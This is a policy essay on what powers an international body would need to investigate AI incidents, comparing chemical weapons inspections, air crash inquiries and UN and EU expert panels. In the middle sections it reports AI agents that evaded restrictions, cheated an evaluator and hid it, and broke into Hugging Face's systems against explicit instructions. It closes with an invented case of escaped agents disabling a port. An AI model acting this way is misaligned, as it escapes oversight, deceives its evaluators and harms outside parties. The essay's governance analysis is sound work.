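The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and companies against unreasonable searches. The US Justice Department's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996) concluded that inspections would be constitutional if, outside emergencies, the government first obtained the owner's consent or a warrant. Congress followed this approach in a 1998 statute, published by GovInfo, which requires officials to ask for consent before an inspection. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials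 can apply for an administrative warrant, which does not require suspicion of a crime. For a challenge inspection, they need a criminal search warrant, which a judge grants only if there is probable cause (OpenJurist, *22 USC 6725*).

A judge could therefore block an inspection that the United States has promised not to refuse. The government might also have to show the judge intelligence that it would rather keep secret. Congress also allowed the president to refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, and barred samples collected in the United States from being sent to foreign laboratories.

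An AI treaty would probably face similar demands in Congress. A ban on sending logs or weights abroad would be tolerable if investigators could examine them in the United States. A presidential veto over investigations would be more damaging, because officials would be most likely to cite national security for the most capable American models.

### Sarin in Ghouta

Syria had not joined the convention when its civil war began. But the UN Secretary-General can investigate reports of chemical or biological attacks anywhere under the Secretary-General's Mechanism, which dates from the 1980s. The mechanism consists mainly of agreed procedures and lists of experts and laboratories. It has no permanent inspectors, and a team needs the host country's consent to enter.

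In March 2013 Syria asked the UN to investigate an attack near Aleppo that the Syrian government blamed on rebels. Syria and the UN then argued for months about which other sites UN investigators could visit. The investigators, led by the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström, reached Damascus on 18 August. Three days later, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a suburban area a few kilometres away.

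The government agreed on 25 August to let the team in, and snipers fired on its convoy the next day. The team had only a few hours at the sites, which other people had already walked through, and it saw signs that some of them were moving munitions. It still examined rocket parts, took soil samples, interviewed survivors and collected blood samples, most of which tested positive for sarin. On 16 September the team reported "clear and convincing evidence" of a sarin attack.

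The team worked quickly largely because it happened to be in Damascus already for a different inquiry. Its mandate did not allow it to say who had fired the rockets, but its report gave the direction from which some had come. Outsiders plotted these directions on a map and found that the lines crossed at a government military base. Later estimates of the rockets' range suggested that the base was too far away to be the launch site. The physical evidence of sarin was solid, but readers had concluded more from the report's measurements than the measurements could support.

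Syria agreed to join the convention and give up its chemical weapons. The report was probably not the main reason, because the United States was threatening air strikes and had reached a disarmament deal with Russia two days before the report came out.

### Evidence from places inspectors cannot reach

In April 2014 the OPCW's director-general set up a Fact-Finding Mission, with the Syrian government's consent, to investigate reports of chlorine attacks in Syria. In May a bomb struck the team's convoy on the way to Kafr Zeita, a town in rebel territory, and gunmen briefly detained some of its members. The mission then interviewed witnesses in a neighbouring country. By September it had concluded "with a high degree of confidence" that someone had used chlorine in three villages.

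The mission also could not visit Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town where an attack on 4 April 2017 killed dozens of people. It sent a team to Turkey, where some victims had gone for treatment, to attend autopsies and collect blood. Rescue workers and others supplied soil and dead animals from the town. Investigators compared accounts from interviews with medical records, photographs and videos to check whether the timing and symptoms agreed.

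The Syrian government, which denied responsibility, gave the mission its own samples from the crater, and laboratories found sarin in these as well. Matching results from two opposing sides made it much less likely that either had fabricated the evidence of sarin, though they did not establish how the sarin got there.

Investigators also have to document who has held a sample from its collection to its analysis. When OPCW inspectors collect a sample, they photograph and seal it and record every transfer. They then send portions to at least two approved laboratories, along with control samples whose contents the OPCW knows. If a rescue worker brings in the sample, the inspectors can document only what happens after they receive it. The mission therefore asked who had collected such samples and how, and looked for photographs or videos of the collection. It relied on these samples only in combination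 with other evidence.

An AI body would need the same approach for a server log from a hacked company, because a hash taken when the body receives the log cannot show whether someone changed it earlier.

Evidence can be lost even when the government cooperates. In August 2025, after the fall of Assad, former Syrian weapons experts told the OPCW that there were 75 undeclared cylinders at a base near Aleppo. The OPCW advised the new authorities to keep them there but postponed its visit for safety reasons. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials said someone had removed them on 24 December and they had reportedly ended up as scrap. The inspectors found only parts that may have come from the cylinders, and Syria opened an investigation.

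### The dispute over Douma

On 7 April 2018, an attack on Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus, killed about 43 people and injured more than 500, according to Greengarden. Government forces took control of the town within days, so the Fact-Finding Mission could visit, but security problems delayed it until 21 April. It took samples and examined two yellow gas cylinders, one on a roof terrace and one on a bed below a hole in the ceiling. It could not examine the bodies. In March 2019, it reported reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon.

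Two OPCW inspectors disagreed with parts of the analysis. Ian Henderson, an engineer, argued in an internal assessment leaked in May 2019 that the cylinders were more probably placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. The second inspector had complained in an email, later published by WikiLeaks, that a draft report misrepresented the evidence. He thought the traces of chlorine compounds were too weak to support the draft's conclusions and that the victims' symptoms did not fit chlorine well. Russia and Syria cited the leaks as evidence that rebels had staged the attack.

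The OPCW commissioned an inquiry into the leaks. In February 2020, the inquiry reported that Henderson had played only a minor supporting role, and that the second inspector had left the organisation before most of the analysis was done. The director-general, Fernando Arias, said the two men could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. Henderson disputed this account of his role.

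This reply did little to settle the technical argument. An OPCW report of January 2023 addressed it more directly. Its investigators had outside specialists model how the cylinders fell and how the gas spread, and considered whether someone could have staged the scene. They found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders.

The 2023 report makes a staged attack much less plausible, but it came almost five years after the event. The OPCW would probably have lost less trust if it had published Henderson's assessment in 2019 together with its reasons for rejecting it. An AI body should expect its staff to disagree about ambiguous logs and could decide in advance how to publish dissenting views.

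### Whether it happened, and who did it

The Fact-Finding Mission had to establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, but its mandate excluded identifying who (International Peace Institute, 2017). This limit made it easier for Syria to consent and for its ally Russia to go along. The two questions also need different evidence. A blood sample can prove exposure to sarin, but investigators may need flight records, intercepted messages or testimony from soldiers to identify the attacker.

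In 2015 the UN Security Council created a separate body, the Joint Investigative Mechanism, to identify those responsible. It attributed four attacks to the Syrian government and two to the armed group Islamic State. Russia vetoed its renewal in November 2017. At the time of the Douma attack five months later, no international body had the task of identifying those responsible, but the Fact-Finding Mission could still investigate whether the attack had happened. If one body had done both jobs, the veto might have ended the fact-finding too.

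In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to have its staff identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The resulting Investigation and Identification Team takes cases in which the Fact-Finding Mission has found that someone used or probably used chemical weapons. Russia's mission to the United Nations still calls the team illegitimate and says Western countries pushed the decision through in violation of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

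The team's fifth report, published in January 2026, concludes that there are reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian helicopter dropped at least one cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people. Syria's new government had provided access and original documents. Arias says the team's mandate does not extend to other countries, where members would have to decide on attribution case by case.

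An AI body could also separate what happened from who was responsible, but less cleanly. Investigators who match a victim's log to a developer's transcript identify the company whose model was involved, even if they say nothing about responsibility. They could still leave others to decide who gave the agent its instructions, or whether the developer or its customer was at fault.

### Air crashes and investigation without blame

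Air crash investigators also avoid assigning responsibility, mainly so that people will be willing to explain their mistakes. Their rules are in Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains. The annex makes preventing accidents the sole objective of an investigation and excludes apportioning "blame or liability". It also restricts the release of evidence such as cockpit voice recordings and witness statements. Police and courts can run separate inquiries.

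ICAO does not normally investigate crashes. The country where a crash occurs leads the investigation but can hand it to another country. Other countries have rights that depend on their connection to the flight.

| Country | Rights under Annex 13 |
|---|---|
| Where the crash occurred | Leads the investigation and controls the wreckage and recorders |
| Where the aircraft was registered, designed or built, or where its operator is based | Sends a representative who can examine the wreckage, see all relevant evidence and attend the reading of the recorders |
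| Whose citizens died or were seriously injured | Can send an expert to visit the site and receive facts approved for release |

The leading country must send its draft report to the countries in the second row, which normally have 60 days to comment. It must then amend the report or, if a commenting country wishes, attach that country's comments. Readers can therefore see an objection in the report itself, whereas with Douma they had to wait for a leak.

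This system is weak when the country leading the investigation may have caused the crash. In January 2020 Iran's armed forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran denied it for three days before admitting it. Because the crash happened on its territory, Iran led the investigation. It kept the flight recorders until July, when French specialists read them in Paris with representatives of other countries present. Iran's final report attributed the shootdown to a missile crew's error. Canada and Ukraine objected that the report did not adequately explain why the error had happened or why Iran had left its airspace open.

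The other countries' rights let outsiders hear the recordings, though they did not prevent the delay. By contrast, OpenAI itself assembled the datasets for METR. If the victim's representatives and independent experts could attend when a developer extracted its logs, the developer would find it harder to leave something out unnoticed.

### Korean Air Lines 007, with and without the recorders

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 near the island of Sakhalin, killing all 269 people on board. The Boeing 747 was flying from Anchorage to Seoul and had strayed hundreds of kilometres off course into Soviet airspace. The Soviet government first denied knowing what had happened to the plane, then said it had been on a spying mission.

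ICAO's governing council ordered a special investigation, which reported that December. The investigators had no flight recorders and almost no wreckage, so they used air traffic control records, weather data and simulations to work out which errors could have produced the route. Soviet divers had found the recorders in October, but the government kept this secret and had its ships continue a fake search.

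In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin disclosed that the recorders existed. ICAO received the tapes in January 1993, reopened its investigation and completed a second report that year. Russia also provided recordings of Soviet military communications.

| Question | 1983 report | 1993 report |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the aircraft leave its route? | Probably either a wrongly entered longitude in the navigation system, or an autopilot left on a fixed compass heading | The autopilot held a fixed heading |
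| Did the crew know? | No evidence that they did | They did not notice for more than five hours |
| Did the fighter warn them? | Could not confirm Soviet claims of radio calls and warning shots | No attempt at radio contact, and the crew probably could not have seen the shots |
| Did Soviet commanders identify the aircraft properly? | They assumed it was a spy plane and did not make exhaustive efforts to check | The same conclusion, with more evidence |

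The 1983 investigators did not have the flight recorders, but one of their two preferred explanations for the route was correct, and their criticism of the Soviet effort to identify the aircraft held up. However, ICAO's technical commission could not confirm any of the explanations, and for ten years nobody refuted the Soviet account of the warnings.

Soviet documents released in 1992 help explain the secrecy. The defence minister and the head of the KGB had advised against releasing the tapes, partly because Western countries could use them to show that the fighter had not tried to make radio contact. Investigators should not accept an AI developer's summary as a substitute for its logs, whatever the developer's reasons for withholding them.

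If an AI body cannot get the logs, it could publish the explanations that fit the outside evidence and name the records that would distinguish between them. Governments could still act on such a report. In May 1984, ICAO's members adopted an amendment barring states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, although they did not know why Korean Air Lines Flight 007 had gone off course.

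ICAO could reopen the case only because the Soviet government had kept the tapes. Routine deletion could have removed equivalent AI logs before the first report was finished. Even with the tapes, ICAO could not tell whether the crew had forgotten to switch the autopilot to the navigation system or had switched it too late for the system to take over. The crew made the mistake soon after take-off, but the cockpit voice recorder kept only about the last 30 minutes of the flight. An AI agent that runs for days can also make its decisive error early, so a log that keeps only the end of a run might not include it.

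## What can an expert panel establish if it cannot demand evidence?

The investigators of Flight 007 waited ten years for the flight recorders. Many expert panels never get comparable evidence because they have no right to demand it. They can start work without anyone's consent, but a company or government can limit what they find by withholding records.

### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025. Governments had agreed on the idea a year earlier in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology. Under the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel synthesises and analyses existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It publishes one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive",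 and can add shorter briefs on particular topics. Military AI is outside its mandate, so it could not have examined the Minab strike.

The 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and none may work for the UN. Secretary-General António Guterres said they were selected from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, and its representative complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen them. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

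The resolution gives the panel no power to demand records, visit a company or question its staff. Members may "consult informally with external experts", but those experts can refuse.

### The brief on the Hugging Face incident

On 21 September 2026, two months after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief. The brief drew on both companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research, according to the panel's web summary, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

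The panel concluded that between May and July, OpenAI's agents had evaded restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broken into parts of both companies' systems, without a human directing the individual steps. It called this one of the clearest real-world warnings yet that people might lose control of AI through misalignment, where capable agents pursue goals that conflict with what people intended. The panel warned that stopping this attack does not show that people will keep control of later systems, because more capable agents may be better at finding loopholes and hiding their actions.

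The panel described practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments could consider, but it made no recommendations. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI went further in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), announcing that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". That is a lot to conclude from this incident. Hugging Face eventually shut the agents out, and the press release also notes a neglect of basic cybersecurity practices. Companies that use ordinary safeguards properly may therefore still be able to stop agents like these.

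### What could the panel check for itself?

The panel could compare the published accounts with one another, but not with OpenAI's records.

| Conclusion | Main public evidence | What the panel could check |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke into Hugging Face | Disclosures by both companies | Whether the accounts agree, and the code and evidence that Hugging Face published |
| Agents were already evading restrictions in May | OpenAI's technical report | Very little, because METR saw only one transcript from before 6 July |
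| Agents cheated and tried to hide it | METR's analysis of transcripts that OpenAI supplied | The thirty excerpts that OpenAI let METR publish |
| Training can produce misaligned goals | Published experiments, and OpenAI's account of its own training | The experiments, but not OpenAI's training records |

The conclusion about the break-in is the best supported of these, because the victim and the developer each had their own records. The conclusion about training matters most for preventing another incident, but the panel had less evidence for it. Bengio said in the press release that the incident "raises serious questions about the way AI agents are currently trained". His concern is reasonable given what OpenAI found about its own training, but even METR, which had more access than the panel, could not trace the cause.

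The panel also benefited from waiting. If it had published in early August, before METR corrected OpenAI's first explanation of the attack, it would probably have repeated that explanation, much as the IAEA's advisory group repeated the Soviet explanation of Chernobyl.

### Model behaviour or corporate failure?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel described a company's failure as a problem with its models. In their view, the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. The agents had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical route. Tucker and colleagues object to phrases such as "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail", which leave out the people who designed and ran the test. They prefer corporate liability because it gives governments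 a reason to act without first settling whether AI might one day escape human control.

There is good evidence for much of this. Many of the benchmark's tasks had no permitted solution, and OpenAI staff had seen warning signs weeks before the attack. But OpenAI had told the agents to use only one specified vulnerability, and the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. An agent that breaks an explicit instruction is not simply doing what its developer built it to do. The company may have been careless, and the model may also have been misaligned. Even a careful company would want to know why its agents ignored the instruction.

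The panel had anticipated part of the objection. Tucker and colleagues quote its explanation that words such as "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and "follow from deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". Qinghua Lu, a member of the panel, called in the press release for safeguards covering "both the AI itself and the system around it". The brief also discusses liability, but warns that causation and reasonable care are hard to establish for advanced AI. The panel could not have recommended new liability rules without going outside its mandate, but it could have written more about OpenAI's decisions, because it can describe a failure without recommending a policy.

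The available evidence may partly explain the imbalance. OpenAI's agreement with METR covered the agents' behaviour but not the company's safeguards. The panel therefore had a detailed outside account of what the agents wrote and did, but relied mostly on OpenAI for information about what its managers knew and decided. A company that lets outsiders study its models but not its management can influence what a later panel can write about.

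Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel read human motives into the agents' messages, as when it wrote that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" to benefit the group. It would have been safer to report what the agents wrote and what they then did. That would still be useful evidence, and readers could accept it whether or not they think an agent can have motives.

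### Who are the experts, and who pays them?

Readers who cannot check the evidence have to trust the people who assessed it. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had not published its members' interests. The panel had named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions of their funding. It had written in its first report that "no member endorses every point" but had not shown where members disagreed. It had also warned that developers carry out many safety assessments themselves, yet it relied heavily on developers' evidence for its own claims about what AI can do.

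Four of the UN AI panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. According to the same article, briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and governments left the panel's rules of procedure out of the resolution because they could not agree on them. Four days after the brief came out, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

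These ties do not show that anyone changed a conclusion, and Tucker and colleagues say they do not doubt the integrity of the panel's prominent members. Dignum herself served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating such a panel.

The AI panel has the advantage of not needing governments or the UN to approve its findings, whereas governments go through the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line before publication. Candidates for the AI panel must disclose conflicts of interest when nominated, and members must keep these disclosures up to date, but the resolution does not require anyone to publish them. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database, and the AI panel could do the same at little cost. It could also bar members with ties to a company from working on briefs about that company.

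### The drone in Libya

In March 2021 a different group of UN experts, who monitored an arms embargo for the Security Council, published a report that many people read as the first account of an autonomous weapon attacking humans. The *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) describes how Libya's UN-backed government, with Turkish help, drove back the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020.

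The experts wrote that Haftar's convoys and retreating troops "were subsequently hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", and by other loitering munitions. A loitering munition is a small flying bomb that can circle while it or its operator looks for a target. The experts said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

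The word "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 attacked anyone, and "programmed to" describes what the weapon could do, not what it did in a particular battle. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the report does not say for certain that such weapons killed anyone. *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, treats the use of autonomous weapons as established. It quotes the sentence with an ellipsis in place of the mention of armed drones and the word "or".

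For their account of the fighting, the experts cited confidential military sources, the UN mission in Libya, two published analyses, their own analysis and social media commentary. The pandemic restricted their travel, and they visited Libya in late November 2020, months after the retreat. Haftar's side, whose soldiers might have described the attacks, did not answer the experts' letters.

None of these sources was likely to show how the drone had chosen a target. At least three explanations are possible:

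- An operator watched the drone's video and picked the target.
- An operator entered a location before launch, and the drone flew there without a radio link.
- The drone's software searched an area and selected a person or vehicle by itself.

All three could leave the same wreckage. Theatrum Belli, a French website on military affairs, argued that without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals, nobody could easily say that they had operated fully autonomously. Even intercepted signals would not have been enough, because a drone flying to a preset location can transmit as little as one choosing its own target. Investigators would have needed the drone's stored data or the operator's settings.

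Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported that STM, the Turkish manufacturer of the Kargu drone, denied that it could carry out autonomous strikes. STM had an interest in denying this, although it had also advertised the Kargu as an autonomous attack drone. The UN declined to comment, according to a press account in the AI Incident Database.

The experts could show a breach of the embargo without settling the question, because they only had to establish that Turkey had sent the drone to Libya. Elsewhere in the same report, they chose claims that outside evidence could support. They used sources that included flight-tracking data and confidential informants to identify at least 505 Russian military cargo flights from Syria to Libya in 2020. They also had recordings of pilots talking to air traffic controllers in Cyprus. They could not see inside the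 aircraft, but their finding did not depend on the cargo, because landing a military aircraft in Libya was itself a violation.

A panel on AI incidents could be similarly selective. It might conclude from a victim's logs that someone had broken into a network, and list the possible explanations for the attack without choosing one.

### The EU's panel can ask somebody with more power

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office on general-purpose models. If the experts have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, they can send the office a "qualified alert" with the facts and their reasons. The European Commission may then demand documents or evaluate the model, but it does not have to. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer if the panel needs it for its work.

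Suspicion is a sensible threshold for an alert from experts who cannot see the records. In September 2026, researchers found AI agents exchanging hacking tips on a public website. In a similar case, the EU panel could send an alert based on the messages and leave the Commission to demand the developer's logs. The UN panel could publish a brief and hope that the developer responded. Because an EU alert comes from scientists rather than a rival government, it may also be less confrontational than a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty.

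The Commission could still be slow or unwilling to act. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its powers took effect in August (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By late November, the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The scientific panel is also new and first met in person on 23 November (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).

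### Where a panel is most useful

Panels are better placed to find patterns across many incidents than to establish the facts of one. Perez had two language models from different developers independently code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. The analysis found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained. The missing element was mostly the technical means to stop the system for physical harms and AI agents, and mostly the legal or institutional authority to do so for informational, economic and societal harms. A company could not have learned this from its own incidents. A panel could repeat such a study every year, although it would miss incidents that never became public.

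An international panel can also make a finding more widely accepted. The UN panel's July report, as summarised in eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*, said that most countries lack the technical capacity to evaluate the most advanced models themselves. Their governments may trust 40 experts from every region more than they trust OpenAI or an American nonprofit that OpenAI invited in. However, the United States opposed the panel's appointment, and American companies hold much of the evidence it would need.

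Wide acceptance does not give a panel access to evidence that others refuse to share. The UN panel cannot see OpenAI's training records, just as the WHO's advisory group on the origins of COVID-19 could not see the files of Wuhan's laboratories. Someone else has to obtain the evidence first, by agreement or by legal order. In the meantime, the panel could state beside each finding whether its own members, an outside investigator or only the company had checked the underlying records. Readers of the September brief would then have known how much of the account of May and June depended on OpenAI's word.

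## Which powers would an AI incident body need, and would governments grant them?

An AI incident body would need several powers that governments have already given to other organisations, and one or two that they have never given to an international body. The table compares the closest precedents. The IAEA has two rows because its powers over nuclear material are much stronger than its powers over accidents.

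| Body | Who can start an inquiry | Deadline for a reply | Access without fresh consent | Power to publish | If a state refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | The WHO itself, on any report, including a rumour | 24 hours, though an acknowledgement is enough | None | Can warn other states, and has warned the public | No penalty, but the WHO should share what it knows if the risk is large enough |
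| IAEA, nuclear material | The agency | No fixed number of days | Yes, in states with the right agreements | Reports to its Board | Finding of non-compliance, loss of technical help, referral to the Security Council |
| IAEA, accidents | The state that had the accident, though affected states can ask questions | "Promptly" | None | Passes on what the state reports | No penalty |
| OPCW | A member state | 10 days | Yes, by challenge inspection, which no state had requested by July 2025 | Reports to members, and has published its findings on Syria | Members can suspend the state's rights or take the case to the UN |
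| ICAO | The country where the crash occurred, or in rare cases ICAO's council | None for questions, and normally 60 days for comments on a draft report | For countries connected with the flight, but not for ICAO | The leading country publishes, with any objections attached | No penalty in the investigation rules |

Governments have agreed to answer questions much more readily than to admit inspectors. They agreed in advance to inspections for nuclear material and chemical weapons, where each state wanted to check on its rivals. They refused inspections for outbreaks and left them out of the rules on nuclear accidents, where the host mostly risks embarrassment. When an AI agent escapes from a test and damages another country's systems, it looks like an accident to the country where it started but an attack to the country it harmed, so governments could follow either precedent.

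A government is also more likely to accept inspections if it does not know whether it will be accusing another country or being inspected itself. Governments were roughly in that position with chemical plants, which many countries have. With the most advanced AI models, the United States and China can expect to be inspected, while most other governments can expect to be victims of incidents.

### What existing proposals say about investigation

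In December 2023 the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence published an interim report that listed seven functions for international AI governance. The sixth was to monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency responses, with the WHO and the IAEA as models for reporting. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), did not recommend a new agency. It said that the case for one with powers of verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far", and that governments had little appetite for an expensive organisation. It proposed a twice-yearly meeting where governments could voluntarily share AI incidents that had overstretched their own agencies.

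The final report still sketches what a later agency might do, including "receiving and investigating reports of incidents or misuses". It does not specify whom the agency could question, which records it could see or what would happen if someone refused. It suggests that governments might reconsider if, for instance, someone deployed AI systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state. For several days in July 2026, Hugging Face faced an intruder that it could not trace. The advisory body also warned that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to emerge, which is a good argument for agreeing on investigation powers before an incident occurs.

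Two proposals from outside the UN are more ambitious but address different problems. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an organisation that would certify countries, rather than companies, by checking whether their regulators enforce agreed standards. Members could then refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, or to sell those countries AI chips. Certification covers a country's rules in general, so it would not help investigators find out what an agent did in a particular incident. But the threat of losing it could give a government a reason to cooperate with them.

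The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty in 2025. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's reporting law, and would provide for inspections of suspected sites to find hidden chips and forbidden training. It would be much less useful when a permitted model damages another country's systems.

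The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a meeting at which most participants wanted cross-border infrastructure, because an incident in one country can involve a model from a second running on servers in a third. Others doubted that countries with different risk tolerances and institutions would agree on common standards. The summary's recommendations for international institutions include secure channels for sharing information, help for poorer countries, and reporting systems that can exchange data without identical laws. These measures would help governments share what they already know, but would not oblige anyone to hand over new evidence.

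A body also needs a rule for deciding which reports deserve its attention. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) develops eight criteria and tries them on ten incidents. The criteria form a flowchart for deciding whether to escalate an incident for international coordination, alert other countries, or discard it. If a developer loses control of a model or someone steals the weights, the incident is escalated directly, even if nobody has been harmed yet. California's law, by contrast, counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage.

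The first criterion is whether AI was a cause, but an investigating body may face cases where nobody can confirm that AI was involved. Gomez and colleagues allow for different levels of confidence at this step, and a body should probably let a report proceed on reasonable suspicion. The criteria also follow existing exemptions for military AI, so the one case of military targeting was excluded. An incident that meets every criterion reaches the international level, but the criteria provide no way for anyone there to obtain missing evidence.

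The latest proposal comes from UN Secretary-General António Guterres. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he asked governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, and called for more transparency about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists the framework's elements, which include common approaches to testing and "independent evaluation and oversight of advanced AI models". None of these elements settles who would investigate an incident. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. Testing a model for risks is a different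 task from investigating an incident that has already happened. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to take the proposal further.

### Seven powers, from least to most intrusive

Between sharing reports and inspecting laboratories there are several intermediate steps. The table sets them out, with what governments have accepted or refused elsewhere.

| Power | What it would mean for AI | Have governments accepted something similar? |
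|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect unofficial reports | Take tips, news and victims' logs from anyone, and protect the source | Yes, for outbreaks, but with weaker protection for sources |
| 2. Request clarification | An acknowledgement within 24 hours and a full answer within 10 days | Yes, for outbreaks and chemical weapons |
| 3. Require preservation | The developer stops deletion, freezes the model version and lodges a hash of its logs | Partly: a country must protect the evidence after an air crash |
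| 4. Request documents | Logs, the agents' instructions, and records of tests and permissions | Yes, for nuclear material, but China withheld patient records from the WHO's scientists |
| 5. Send a mission | Investigators read records on the developer's premises and interview staff | Yes, for nuclear material and chemical weapons, but not for outbreaks |
| 6. Test the model | Investigators query the frozen version under managed access | Only in the EU |
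| 7. Publish a refusal | The body names who refused what, and reports what other evidence shows | Only weakly: in 2024 governments declined to oblige the WHO to share its information after 48 hours without an acceptance |

The body's staff should be able to use the first four powers without anyone's approval. If only governments could trigger them, the body would depend on a victim willing to accuse the United States or China. Staff should send the demand for preservation with the first request for clarification.

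Missions and model tests cost more and expose more secrets, so member states will want some control over them. The body could copy the rule in the chemical weapons treaty, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

The body would need the power to publish refusals from the beginning, even though publication is the last step. If it could not publish them, a state would lose little by ignoring its earlier requests. A useful notice would include the question, the date and the reason the state gave, and would distinguish refusals by a government from refusals by a company.

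Each member would also need a law that lets it obtain evidence from its own companies, like the one the United States passed for chemical inspections. Otherwise, a government that wanted to cooperate might be unable to make a laboratory comply. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators enforceable access to the evidence needed to decide whether to stop an AI system. A law granting this access could also let them pass the evidence to an international body.

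### An invented case: the port in state B

On 23 September 2026 Australia's prime minister revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The following case is invented, but governments already face similar problems.

At 02:10 on day 0, the booking system at state B's largest port stops working. Someone has logged in with a contractor's password, sent 12,400 requests in three hours and deleted the backups. The cranes stand idle for 31 hours. On day 1, a newspaper in state B quotes an unnamed employee of an AI laboratory in state A, who says the laboratory's agents escaped from a test and caused the damage.

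The same day, the body copies the port's logs and asks the port's cloud provider to stop deleting its own logs. The copied logs contain the name of a server that does not belong to the port. Without mentioning the employee, the body sends this name and the times of the attack to A's government and the laboratory, and asks them to preserve their records.

| Day | A cooperates | A refuses |
|---|---|---|
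| 2 | A acknowledges the request. The laboratory stops deletion, freezes the models it was testing and lodges a hash of its logs. | A acknowledges the request in one line and does not mention preservation. |
| 4 | The laboratory reports that it knows of no involvement. The body asks it to search for the server name. | The body asks the cloud companies that relayed the attack to keep their records. |
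| 6 | The search finds 40 agents that used the server. | A cloud company in state C confirms that a customer in A rented the machines, but will not name the customer without a court order. |
| 11 | The full answer arrives, with the agents' instructions. | A denies the report and cites national security. |
| 14 | Five investigators begin reading transcripts at the laboratory. | The body offers a narrower check, in which a program compares the two sets of logs and reveals only the number of matches. |
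| 21 | Investigators start testing the frozen model. | A has not replied. The body informs its members. |
| 45 | The body sends a draft report to A, B and the laboratory, which have 30 days to comment. | The body publishes an interim report that records the refusal. |
| 75 | The body publishes its final report, with any objections attached. | A court in C releases the customer's name. It is a company that resells computing power and has kept no record of its own customers. |

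The laboratory's denial on day 4 could be honest. Hugging Face announced the intrusion into its systems four days before the two companies established that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Without the server name, the inquiry in the first column might have ended on day 4.

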